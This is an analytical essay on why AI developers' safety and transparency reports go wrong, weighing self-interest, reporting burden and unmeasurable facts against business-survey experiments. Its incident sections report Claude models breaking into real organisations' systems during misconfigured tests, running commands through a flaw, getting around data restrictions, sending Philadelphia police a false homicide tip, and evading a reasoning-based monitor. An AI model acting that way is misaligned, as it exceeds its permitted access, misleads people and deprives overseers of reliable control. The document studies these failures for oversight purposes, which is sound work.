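The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. A company can then break the promise or change it. The largest developers have weakened key commitments as their models have grown more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and developers announce weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. When a company drops a promise it would not have kept, its framework describes its practice more accurately, but the public loses whatever protection the promise gave.

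Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence people show in the official structure is "in no way fraudulent", and that staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They also blame part of the problem on conflicting outside rules. An organisation that cannot satisfy every rule in its daily work may satisfy them all on paper. More reporting regimes could therefore widen the gap between reports and practice, although the three American states have limited this danger by copying the same wording. Meyer and Rowan were theorising about schools, hospitals and agencies, and nobody has measured how well their account fits AI developers.

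### Safetywashing

Critics use "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean presenting work as progress on safety when it does little to make AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) concerns one version, in which a company presents a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

Suppose a developer measures honesty with tricky factual questions. A model that knows more will get more of them right, so the score rises with each new model even if the developer has done nothing about lying. The system card can then report a real 15-point gain but mislabel it as an improvement in "honesty". Ren and colleagues recommend safety tests whose scores don't rise automatically with general ability, and say that developers should claim improved safety only when they have made progress beyond what gains in general ability explain.

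They name public relations as one cause, but there are innocent ones too. For example, research from a safety team is often labelled "safety" by default. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) connects safetywashing with organisations that treat safety as box-ticking and never come to understand the risks. Chae and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include satisfying formal metrics that do not make anything safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) classes model audits and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" when nobody considers how they lead to safe outcomes.

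Critics can easily make that last charge against almost any report. To make it fairly, a critic has to explain why the work a company showcases does not adequately address the risk, as *Beware safety-washing* recommends.

### Why the worst performers stay silent

Economists have worked out how self-interest and the cost of reporting combine. In a simple example, many companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and earns an amount equal to the score its customers believe it has. It can publish a report that proves its score, or say nothing.

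If reporting were no burden, almost every company would publish its score. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, customers would at first assume that a silent company scores 50, the average, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. The remaining silent companies would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue down the scale until customers took silence as a sign of a very low score.

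Now suppose publishing a report takes 10 points off a company's payoff. A company publishes only if its score minus 10 is higher than the average score of the silent companies. When every company is silent, the average is 50, so those scoring above 60 publish. The remaining silent companies average 30, so those above 40 publish, and the cut-off keeps falling to 30, 25 and 22.5. It settles at 20, because the silent companies then average 10 and a company scoring exactly 20 gets 10 whether or not it publishes.

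In general, if the cut-off is t, the companies that stay silent average t/2. If a report costs c, the company at the cut-off is indifferent between reporting and staying silent when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

| Cost of a report | Companies that stay silent | Score that customers assume for a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically none | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Those below 50 | 25 |
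| 50 or more | All | 50 |

Jovanovic and Verrecchia developed the theory behind this example in the early 1980s. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises Verrecchia's version, in which the cost of disclosure creates a threshold above which a manager releases information and below which they withhold it. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) concludes that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society and that the theory does not support making it compulsory. But Jovanovic cautioned that these results may hold only under the model's assumption that companies cannot lie.

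The example assumes that reports are truthful, checkable and voluntary, but outsiders can rarely check an AI developer's test results, and the law now requires many of the reports. Developers still decide how much detail to give in a compulsory report, and the theory applies best to that choice.

The example also assumes that customers know the company has a score to hide. If some companies never measured their safety, a company with bad results can keep quiet and pass for one of them. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* builds on this possibility, which may apply well to AI developers because many questions about their models have no agreed test.

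The table also shows how reporting burden can hide self-interest. Customers treat a silent company with a score of 5 as if it scored 10 when the cost of reporting is 10, and as if it scored 25 when the cost is 25, because better companies are then silent too. At the higher cost, outsiders can't distinguish a company with a score of 40, which is silent only because of the cost, from the company with a score of 5, which would be silent at either cost. The workload and self-interest explanations can therefore both hold in the same industry. Cutting the cost from 25 to 10 would lead every company between 20 and 50 to report and leave the worst ones exposed. But the cut has to come from making the same facts easier to report, because deleting the awkward questions would lower the cost while protecting the worst companies.

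A company might also hide its strengths. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models an AI company that has verified a danger in its own model. A public warning helps others to fix the problem, but a rival can also infer from it that the company has built something powerful, and may speed up. A more advanced company risks more by issuing a warning because it has a bigger lead to lose.

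Suppose, for illustration, that a warning is worth 40 to either company, and that the cost of preparing it is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If its rival speeds up after a warning, the more advanced company loses 30 and the less advanced one loses 10. If this happens after half of all warnings, the expected losses are 15 and 5. The more advanced company then warns only when preparation costs less than 25, and the less advanced one only when it costs less than 35. The public therefore hears about 25% of the dangers found by the more advanced company, whose models probably matter most, and 35% of those found by the other. Doubling the range of preparation costs would halve both percentages.

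Ding offers no data on how often companies withhold warnings, and the model lets them stay silent but not lie.

### The people who fill in the forms

The main reply to this argument is that the people who fill in the forms rarely stand to gain from a false answer. Many respondents to the Dutch survey were conscientious about accuracy. An engineer who writes up an incident may own shares in the company, but one candid paragraph will hardly change the shares' value. Many safety researchers took the job because they worry about these risks.

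Self-interest can therefore distort a report only if the executives who would gain can influence what somebody else writes. They can do this by signing off on the text, or through pressure of the kind that OpenAI's employees described to Reuters. OpenAI's new procedure lets any employee flag a suspected incident, and Fried and Sabin report that employees who are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership, though that will not help much if senior leadership overruled them.

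Executives can't read everything, however. They will check the few answers that could stop a launch or make the news, and leave the rest to whoever has the task. Self-interest is a good explanation for why a report omits an incident, but it doesn't explain errors scattered through routine answers very well, because nobody benefits from a wrong release date or a muddled list of supported languages.

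Even an error that flatters the company may be an honest mistake. Brinsa describes tests in which Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was inside a simulation with no internet access. Someone had misconfigured the test machines, and three Claude models used the open connection to get into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April 2026, and Anthropic found them in late July. A report written in June that called those tests isolated would have been false and made Anthropic look better, but its writers would have believed it.

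## The case that developers are asked for facts they cannot yet measure

An honest writer with plenty of time can still get a report wrong, as with the tests that Anthropic believed were isolated. According to the measurement explanation, many such errors occur because the person filling in the form cannot get the required fact and writes down the best available substitute. Neither a shorter form nor a larger fine would correct that answer.

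### When the records lack the answer

A record mismatch is a gap between what a form asks for and what the organisation records or can measure. The Dutch evaluation found that errors were most common where these gaps occurred. In 2005, Mojca Bavdaž of the University of Ljubljana studied them more closely by visiting 28 Slovenian businesses that had to complete a quarterly survey of their sales, stocks and staff. *Sources of Measurement Errors in Business Surveys* describes what happened when the survey asked the businesses to divide their turnover by type of buyer.

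Many of the businesses kept no such breakdown. Some made a rough estimate from what they knew of their trade. Others worked out percentages for one period and reused them in later quarters. *The Response Process in Recurring Business Surveys* (Bavdaž, 2006) describes one respondent who, because a researcher was visiting, recalculated his percentages and got significantly different results. He then promised that his data would be much more accurate in future because he would keep using the new percentages.

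When respondents asked the statistical office for advice, its staff sometimes approved this method. Bavdaž suspects that this led respondents to submit errors where they would otherwise have left blanks. Such errors are harder for the office to detect than blanks, because an invented percentage looks like a real one.

The law allowed penalties for missing, late or inaccurate answers, and more than 90% of the forms eventually came back. But the threat of a penalty can't supply figures that a business never recorded. Some reluctant businesses, after repeated contact from the office, sent in very rough estimates or ignored questions that applied to them.

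*The multidimensional integral business survey response model* (Bavdaž, 2010) proposes a general model of how businesses answer surveys. The Slovenian cases fall into four levels, according to how much of the answer a business already had.

| How available the answer is | Case from the Slovenian survey | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to hand | The accounts contain last month's turnover | A provisional figure, because the form is due before the accounts are final |
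| Needs assembling | A large firm must regroup its own product lines into the survey's categories | Sales in the wrong category |
| Can only be estimated | A firm knows its buyers but has never split turnover between them | A rough estimate, or an old one reused |
| Does not exist | A firm that holds no data about its buyers gets the same question | A guess or a blank |

The study was qualitative, so it gives no error rate for any level, but the levels help separate the workload explanation from the measurement explanation. Extra time will improve an answer that the respondent has to assemble from existing data, but if the data do not exist, the respondent will have to guess however much time they have.

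### Five items from AI reports

Reports by AI developers contain items from most of this scale.

| Item | Availability | What the developer can know |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Needs assembling | A close total, from records of its chips and how long they ran |
| Origin of the training data | Partly recorded, partly open to estimate | Which sites and vendors supplied the data, but seldom who owns each item or whether they consented |
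| Whether a model crossed a capability threshold | Can be estimated at best | The model's test scores, but not reliably what they imply about a real attack |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | No agreed measurement exists | How staff use the model, which safeguards apply and which failures have come to light |
| Number of safety incidents | A minimum only | How many incidents somebody has noticed |

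Training compute is the easiest of the five to measure. A common approximation multiplies the number of weights in the model by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and then by six. For a model with 400 billion weights and 45 trillion tokens, this gives 1.08 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold. If the company had overestimated the tokens by 10%, the true figure would be just below it. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, which other teams may have carried out. The total could be wrong, but someone with access to the records could correct it.

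Developers find it harder to establish where their data came from. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect developers to know or control parts of the supply chain when they work directly with the people who produce the data. But a company that copies billions of web pages can be sure that it holds copyrighted material, because copyright begins when somebody creates a work, and still not know who owns it. However, companies also withhold details that they do have.

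A developer may not know whether its model has passed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections against the model's misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the threshold that required them, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude 4 You*. A form that allowed only "yes" or "no" would have forced Anthropic to claim a certainty it lacked. More testing would help only up to a point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

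Catastrophic risk from internal use is the hardest item to measure, because no such catastrophe has ever happened. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover threats in which people deliberately cause the harm. A regulator can check the reasoning in such an argument but has no measured risk to compare the conclusion with.

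The argument does rest on facts that a company can know, such as how well its monitoring performed in a stress test. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that developers may withhold these results. A quarterly summary on internal use therefore combines a conclusion that can't be measured with supporting evidence that can, and the difficulty of the conclusion doesn't excuse a company for omitting the evidence.

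### A false tip and a missing incident

A company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic noticed some of its own late. On 9 October 2026 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions on data, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

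Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. It forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". One page had a form that the Philadelphia police use to collect tips on unsolved murders. On 18 July the model wrote in it that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website had given no description.

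The police did not know about the model's false tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), citing the police statement, says Anthropic notified them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

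The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes the criticism as being about the time Anthropic took to report. The police statement quoted by Bot Mutiny objects to a two-month delay in "detecting and reporting", and the two have different remedies. If Anthropic discovered the tip in late September, nearly all of the delay was ignorance, and no reporting duty could have shortened it, because nobody can report what nobody has noticed. If staff had found it in July, the delay would have been a choice. (The state deadlines would probably not have applied in either case, since a fake tip in a spam folder would hardly count as a critical safety incident.)

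The dates are clearer for the misconfigured tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did during a test) and announced three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it used AI agents for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

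Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic's public count was too low until it published this result in September, even though it had made a serious attempt to count.

The July report had also explained the incidents wrongly. It called them closer to operational failures and said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After re-running the models with altered evidence and studying their internal activity, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic regretted relying on what the model had said about its own beliefs, and again said it had done so partly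 because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly.

The first explanation made Anthropic look better than the second did, so judged only by its effects, the error was self-serving. But Anthropic corrected it publicly, and the correction required experiments that the company had not yet done in July. A regulator that requires a cause within days may get a similarly mistaken explanation because the developer has not had time to run the necessary experiments.

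### Three gaps in transparency rules

Shen and colleagues, writing about training data disclosures, identify three fallacies in transparency policy, each involving a gap. The specification gap is between a law's goal and the disclosures needed to reach it. The enforcement gap is between what a law requires and what is enforced. The impact gap, which the paper also calls the "outcome gap", is between the disclosed information and any change in developers' practices or the public's understanding.

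In most of the examples given, the specification gap is a different problem from record mismatch, although the two sound alike. California's AB 2013, a law on training data, requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether one particular book is included would need a way to query the data itself. The developer holds the data and could check. Its answer under AB 2013 may well be accurate, but it won't help the novelist because the law asks for too little. The remedy is to ask a more demanding question.

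Some of their examples do support the measurement explanation. The EU's AI Act requires the data used to develop high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", and it is hard to tell when data meet that standard. A test score is valid only if the test questions were not in the training data, yet models sometimes reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on it. An outsider who sees a model reproduce a test question therefore can't be sure that the question was in the training data. The developer can search its own data for exact copies but may miss paraphrases.

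The history of food labels, which Shen and colleagues use to illustrate the enforcement gap, counts against the measurement explanation. Laboratories can measure vitamins, yet when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48% misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. Even so, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture both stopped using random sampling to verify labels. Some of the labels may have been honest, since vitamin C breaks down in storage. Still, being able to measure a fact does not ensure that a company will report it accurately if nobody checks.

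Shen and colleagues also point out that a developer who discloses fully under AB 2013 may invite a copyright lawsuit, while the civil penalties for breaking the disclosure law reach only $2,500 per violation. This gives a company good reason to be vague about data whose origin it knows. The impact gap matters less for accuracy, because people can ignore a report whether or not it is true.

### Ignorance by choice

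The main reply to the measurement explanation is that companies choose what to record. Of the 28 Slovenian businesses, only one had adapted its records to make the survey easier, and Bavdaz found that it had done so mainly to satisfy another legal request. The rest did not fix evident deficiencies. Their reasons included that the office accepted estimates and that they had no motivation to reorganise.

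Four foreign-owned businesses in the same study kept their accounts up to date. Three of them were small, so money and staff don't explain it. Their owners set tough internal reporting requirements, and the small ones had to send their parent companies a monthly report within two weeks. A business's ability to report a fact therefore depends partly on whether someone insists on it.

The January incident at Anthropic fits this reply in part. The company had recorded the model's actions, but no one read the transcripts for about seven months. Deadlines that begin with discovery give a less scrupulous developer a reason to leave transcripts unread, because the deadline never starts if the company doesn't look. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith may also protect that developer, unless a court decides that failing to look was unreasonable.

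Counting incidents makes this temptation worse. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, while another has 60 and detects 10%. The first reports 18 and the second reports 6, so the developer with three times as many incidents looks safer. California's anonymised totals will have a similar weakness, because a rise could mean that models are behaving worse or that developers are searching harder.

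Anthropic's conduct after July doesn't look like chosen ignorance, since it searched more than 3,000 times as many transcripts as before and published an embarrassing result. It also agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees. But effort did not solve everything. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no sign of misalignment this severe. When it tested new monitors on the incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour, but the ones that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

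The reply therefore works well for unread logs but poorly for the chance of a catastrophe. For items in between, a regulator could check whether the company already produces the figure for people it answers to, such as its board or investors. A developer that gives its board a monthly count of monitoring failures could not credibly tell California that it has no such count.

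## Does a longer form produce less accurate answers?

If the workload explanation is right, staff at a company that holds a figure will report it less accurately on a long form than on a short one. Researchers could test this by sending the two forms to similar firms at random and comparing the answers with the truth. Statisticians have randomly assigned long and short forms to businesses, but they have seldom checked the answers against the truth, because they usually run a survey to find out something that nobody has on record.

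### Twenty pages or four

The clearest experiment took place in 2015 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. EU countries must survey businesses about innovation every two years. Where fewer than 70% reply, the EU's statistical office wants a short follow-up survey of some non-respondents. The follow-up should find less innovation than the main survey, because many Belgian firms with nothing new to report say the survey isn't relevant to them, but it generally finds more. Hoskens and Debackere (2024), in *Do long and short innovation survey forms yield comparable results?*, describe how the region tested whether the shorter form was the reason.

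The experiment covered 2,148 firms with 10 to 49 employees, mostly in low-tech manufacturing, wholesale and services. Each firm received, at random, either the official form, which had 20 pages and 41 questions, or a short form, which had four pages and nine questions. Firms could answer on paper or online. The survey was voluntary, and 54% of firms that received the long form replied, compared with 72% of those that received the short one.

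The answers differed even more than the response rates did. The last column of the table comes from the follow-up survey, in which interviewers telephoned some firms that had not replied.

| Share of firms reporting an innovation | Long form | Short form | Short form by phone, firms that had not replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 16% | 33% | 42% |
| Process | 22% | 35% | 34% |
| Organisational | 25% | 42% | 30% |
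| Marketing | 22% | 33% | 29% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the long and short forms, because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for any of the four types. The phone figures are much less certain, and the interval for the 42% figure runs from 27% to 59%. The gap between the forms was statistically clear for all four types in low-tech industry and wholesale, but for none in metals, minerals and repair.

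Hoskens and Debackere conclude that "the mere difference in form length" explains the result. Their design can't establish that, because by their own description the forms also differed in wording. The long form had a full definition before the questions on each type of innovation. The short form had one general definition, in a box that respondents could easily overlook. The word "innovation" appeared only in that box, and the short form's questions were about things that were "new" or "significantly improved". In Dutch, as Hoskens and Debackere point out, "innovation" sounds more impressive than either term, and many owners of small firms don't know the word.

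A "yes" on the long form also led to more questions, some of them about spending that firms do not usually record separately, whereas everyone who received the short form answered the same few extra questions whatever they had said before. The experiment therefore shows that replacing one whole form with the other doubled the reported rate of product innovation, but nobody can tell from these data how much of that came from the number of pages, the definitions or the follow-up questions.

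### Different firms, or different answers?

The two groups of firms were alike when they received the forms, but the firms that replied may have differed between the groups. Perhaps the length of the 20-page form discouraged innovative firms from replying.

Of every 100 firms that received the long form, 54 replied and about 9 reported a new product. Of every 100 that received the short form, 72 replied and about 24 reported one. Suppose every firm willing to complete the long form would also have completed the short one and given the same answers. To account for the difference, about 15 of the 18 extra firms that answered the short form, or about 84%, would need to have reported a new product.

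That is hard to believe of small low-tech firms. When interviewers telephoned the firms that had not replied, 42% reported a new product. If the 18 extra firms had innovated at that rate, the short form would have shown about 22% instead of 33%. On this estimate, differences in who replied could account for more than a third of the gap, and the rest must come from similar firms answering differently. The estimate is rough, since the firms that interviewers reached by phone may not resemble those that reply only when the form is shorter.

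Hoskens and Debackere looked for the same effect in the timing of replies. If the work discouraged innovators from replying, they should have needed more reminders, and the reported rate should have risen over the six months of the survey. It did not. But this is a weak test, because any innovators who never replied because of the long form are missing from the data.

### Which answer was true

Suppose a bakery started selling sourdough last year. Its owner reports a new product on the short form but says on the long form that the bakery has not innovated. By the survey's definition, one of these answers must be wrong. A researcher could find out which by visiting the bakery and checking whether the sourdough meets the definition, but the Flemish researchers had no such check on the firms' answers.

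According to the workload explanation, the owner answered the long form incorrectly. The owner could see that a "yes" would bring pages of questions, so settled for "no". Hoskens and Debackere describe a Dutch case that supports this explanation. In 2011 the national statistical office moved its innovation survey from paper to the web, and the share of innovative firms jumped from 35% to 48%. The web version displayed one question per screen, so respondents could no longer see how much work a "yes" would cause. The office thought some of the rise might be real but attributed more of it to the new format. Its reasoning is plausible and agrees with the experiments on trigger questions, but the two surveys covered different years and the office did not assign the formats at random.

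Evidence from the World Bank points the other way. *Measuring firm-level innovation using short questionnaires* (Cirera and Muzi, 2016) reports an experiment in developing countries. Interviewers first asked firms a short set of innovation questions as part of a general business survey, and later took a long innovation form to a random selection of the same firms. Firms again reported more innovation on the short form. Because the same firms answered both, differences in who replied cannot explain the gap.

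Cirera and Muzi trusted the long form more because its interviewers had probed the answers more thoroughly. On this view, the extra length made the survey more accurate, which is the opposite of what the workload explanation predicts. A manager who had to describe the new product might realise that it did not meet the definition and withdraw a claim that would have stood in a shorter interview.

The World Bank's design also has a weakness, because every firm answered the short questions first. A manager who had already been through one interview might have had less patience for the next. Probing doesn't always lower reported innovation rates, either. The interviewers who telephoned Flemish firms also asked for examples of innovations, or offered some, and recorded the highest rate of product innovation in the whole exercise.

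There may be no fixed fact for either a short or a long form to measure. In a Norwegian experiment that Hoskens and Debackere summarise, some firms received only the innovation questions, while others received them after questions on research and development. In the first group, 36% reported a product or process innovation, compared with 24% in the second. The combined form presumably took longer, but Hoskens and Debackere suggest that the rates differed because firms set a higher bar for calling something an innovation after a section on research. They compare measuring innovation to measuring attitudes, where answers are notoriously sensitive to how a question is asked.

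The OECD's *Oslo Manual*, the international handbook for these surveys, takes no position on whether short or long forms produce more accurate answers. Its 2005 edition recommended short forms for small firms to spare them work. The *Oslo Manual 2018* keeps that advice but cites the Belgian and World Bank experiments and warns that differences between short-form and long-form results may come from the design of the forms.

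The terms that define what an AI developer must report, such as "material change" and "critical safety incident", are at least as open to interpretation as "innovation". If a regulator shortened its form and the number of reported incidents doubled, the Flemish result would be a good reason not to conclude that developers had become more honest or their models more dangerous.

### Vacancies, turnover and investment

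Length may matter less when a question has a clearer answer. A job vacancy is easier to recognise than an innovation, and Germany's Institute for Employment Research counts vacancies in a yearly postal survey. By 2006, fewer than 20% of the firms it contacted were taking part. Kiesl and Rässler (2007), in *Redesigning the German job vacancy survey*, compared the usual eight-page form with an additional one-page survey. More firms answered the one-page survey, but the two surveys' estimates did not differ significantly.

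Kiesl and Rässler studied whether firms that don't respond bias the results, and concluded that nonresponse does not necessarily do so. The result is also evidence against a large effect of length on the answers themselves, although the shorter form could have attracted different firms and also changed what they reported, with the two effects cancelling out. Both forms could also produce the same errors, since a personnel manager who forgets a vacancy at the warehouse when filling in eight pages will probably forget it when filling in one.

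Bank of Italy researchers studied burden in two long-running surveys of Italian firms and changed their conclusion about whether it affects accuracy. In *Response burden and data quality in business surveys* (2018), Bottone, Modugno and Neri reported that firms that felt a high burden tended to give inaccurate figures and to choose the first plausible response to complex questions. That finding would support the workload explanation almost directly. But in the journal version, *Response Burden and Data Quality in Business Surveys* (2021), they found no significant effect on the quality of the figures for turnover and investment.

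In both the working paper and the journal article, firms that felt a high burden were also more likely to drop out of the survey or to skip some important questions, such as those on their expectations of turnover and investment. Where the two versions disagree, the later one deserves more weight, but the disappearance of a result in revision doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

The difference between the questions makes sense. An accountant can copy last year's turnover from the accounts, even when tired. Estimating next year's investment takes judgement and perhaps a conversation with the finance director, so leaving that question blank saves effort. If AI developers behave similarly, a heavy reporting burden would do little harm to answers about the release date or supported languages. It would put at risk the answers that require thought, such as what the company expects its next model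 to be able to do.

The Italian study measured how burdened firms felt, which was not randomly assigned. A firm with disorganized records will find any form burdensome and will also leave more of it blank, so poor records may explain some of the link between the two. Bottone and colleagues found that the amount of work was only one of the things that made a survey feel burdensome.

### Firms that found the form hard work

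A Dutch study shows how misleading such correlations can be. Giesen and Hak left open whether answers to the Structural Business Survey, the form on which many firms had declined to look up their heating bills, became more accurate after Statistics Netherlands shortened it. Giesen and Burger (2013) returned to the question in *Measuring and Understanding Response Quality in the Structural Business Survey Questionnaires*, with data for 2003 to 2007 from about 28,000 responding businesses a year. They also had telephone interviews in which some 2,700 respondents had said whether the form was difficult and whether it was much work.

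They had no true answers to compare the responses with, so they looked for signs that respondents had taken care. They checked whether respondents had filled in five boxes that apply to every business, such as total income and number of workers, and whether the answers were consistent, such as whether a firm with employees also reported spending on wages. They also looked at how much of its costs each firm had put under "other costs", since respondents can use that category to avoid itemising.

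Firms that found the form a lot of work did slightly better than other firms, the opposite of what the workload explanation predicts. Their answers were typically a little more consistent, and they left slightly fewer of the five boxes empty, although the difference in empty boxes did not hold across every firm size and industry.

The most likely reason is that careful respondents, like the conscientious ones Giesen and Hak met, put more work into the form. Their answers to "was this much work?" would then reflect their own effort as well as the burden of the form. The same problem would affect a survey of AI companies' compliance staff.

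The effects of the redesign were also mixed. Two of the consistency checks improved from about 80% to over 95%, another fell from 95% to 75%, and most of the rest hardly changed. The redesign did not change the overall use of "other costs".

The checks that changed most all concerned the workforce, where the form required both a headcount and a figure in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one). In the new electronic version, software added up the headcount from its parts, but respondents had to work out the full-time equivalent themselves on a different screen, and fewer of them did so. The headcount therefore improved partly because software did the addition, while the full-time-equivalent figure got worse even though the form as a whole had become shorter. The official register of businesses also changed that year, which makes it even harder to attribute either result to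 the form's length.

Giesen and Burger warn that fully consistent data can still be wrong, because a respondent may report on the wrong year or the wrong part of the business, or make up plausible numbers. They suggest comparing the answers with another source, such as the accounts that companies file with the chamber of commerce. Agreement between a system card's summary and its results section would likewise show only that somebody had proofread the card, not that the tests had gone as described.

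### Fifty minutes of questions about oneself

Surveys of the public allow larger and cleaner experiments, although respondents answer about themselves and don't need to consult records. In one of the best, *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) sent one of two versions of the European Social Survey to each of 4,000 Austrian households in spring 2021. Half received the full questionnaire, which had 274 questions and an announced length of 50 minutes. The other half received a version that left out 92 questions on democracy and digital contacts and had an announced length of 35 minutes. Both versions included the remaining questions, so this experiment avoids the main weakness of the Flemish one.

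The longer version did not produce more careless answers, although the researchers had expected it to. The response rate was 34% for the long version and 38% for the short one, a small but statistically significant difference. On 121 questions that everybody should have answered, people skipped an average of 3.38 in the long version and 3.20 in the short one, a difference well within what chance could produce.

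One comparison tests fatigue quite directly. Both versions asked respondents, near the end, how much they were like each of 21 imaginary people. A bored respondent can tick the same box for every description. Respondents with the long version had answered many more questions by then, but their answers varied almost exactly as much as those of respondents with the short version. Answers to pairs of questions that should be related were also about equally consistent in both groups.

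The result has limits that matter when applying it to companies. Thirty-five minutes is already long, so the experiment cannot show the effect of lengthening a form from five minutes to 35. Every household got €5 in advance and a voucher for €10 or €25 on completion, which must have made people more patient. The questionnaire had few trigger questions, so answering "no" saved little time. Hanson and colleagues had no outside record of anyone's opinions, so they could look for signs of carelessness but not for false answers.

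Other experiments have found more harm from longer forms. Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017), in *Reduction of measurement error due to survey length*, found strong evidence that answers to the same questions contained more error when the questions came late in a survey. They also found that giving each person only part of the full questionnaire kept the error lower. In an experiment that Hanson and colleagues cite, people left 10% of the items blank in a 24-page questionnaire and 6% in a 15-page one, but the researchers may have made the shorter one by cutting questions that people tend to skip.

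*The Impact of Splitting a Long Online Questionnaire on Data Quality* reports an experiment that compared a long questionnaire with the same questions split into separate parts. People who got the long version wrote shorter answers to the open questions, but they did not skip significantly more questions, rush significantly more or tick the same box more often.

Of these findings, the shorter written answers may be the most relevant to AI reports, which are mostly prose. A tired writer can cut an account of a failed safeguard from three paragraphs to one without saying anything false. Under the definitions used here, this makes the report less complete and perhaps vaguer, but no less accurate.

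### What would settle it for AI developers

A heavier reporting burden fairly reliably reduces the number of answers. Fewer firms replied to the longer forms in Flanders and Germany, and the Italian firms that felt most burdened skipped more questions. But in a review of 25 experiments with paper questionnaires, cited by Hanson and colleagues, only six found a significantly lower response to the longer version. The effect on the accuracy of the answers people do give is mixed. The results range from more error late in a survey to no visible change, and in the World Bank's case the researchers thought the longer form was more accurate.

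An AI developer cannot lawfully ignore a compulsory report, so any answers lost to a longer form would probably appear as blanks, omissions and vague sentences. An experiment could test whether the remaining answers would also become less accurate. It would need forms of randomly chosen length that include some items whose true value the experimenters already know.

Accuracy is easiest to measure when the developer is fictional, because the experimenters know the correct answers. They could write a file of a few hundred pages about a fictional developer, with test results, computing logs, staff messages and an account of an incident. They would recruit people who have done compliance or engineering work and give each of them a day to report on the company. Everyone would answer ten core items with identical wording and definitions, but a randomly chosen half would get a form with 40 further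 items, most of them before the core ones. Keeping the core items identical would separate the effect of length from the effect of wording. The two are confounded in the Flemish result.

The core items should also help to separate the workload explanation from its rivals. Three examples show how.

| Core item | What the file contains | Which errors would be informative |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Logs of five training runs, which the participant must add up | Too high or too low about equally often, and more often on the long form: workload |
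| Number of failed safety tests | Two failures out of 20, both clearly recorded | Too few failures, on either form: self-interest |
| Chance that the model could help someone build a weapon | Test scores that do not settle the question | A confident answer instead of "not known", on either form: measurement |

People reporting on a fictional company have no reason to protect it, so the experimenters would have to give them one. They could promise a random half of the participants a bonus if a reader who sees only the report judges the company to be safe. If errors that favored the company appeared mainly among people with both the bonus and the long form, that would suggest that a longer form makes self-serving errors easier to hide. The experimenters could also let a random subset of participants use an AI system to draft their answers, as developers' staff presumably do. Because an AI system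 does not get bored partway through a long form, the usual effect of length might shrink or disappear.

The experimenters should count people who quit before finishing, and report their missing answers separately from wrong ones. Otherwise the long form could look more accurate only because careless respondents dropped out.

Such an experiment is affordable. Suppose 20% of the core answers are wrong on the short form and the experimenters want to detect a rise to 25%. To meet the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 1,090 answers for each form. With ten core items per person, that would be 109 people per form if each person's mistakes were independent of one another. In practice, careless people make several mistakes. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.1, the number needed grows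 by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 207 people per form, or a little over 400 in total.

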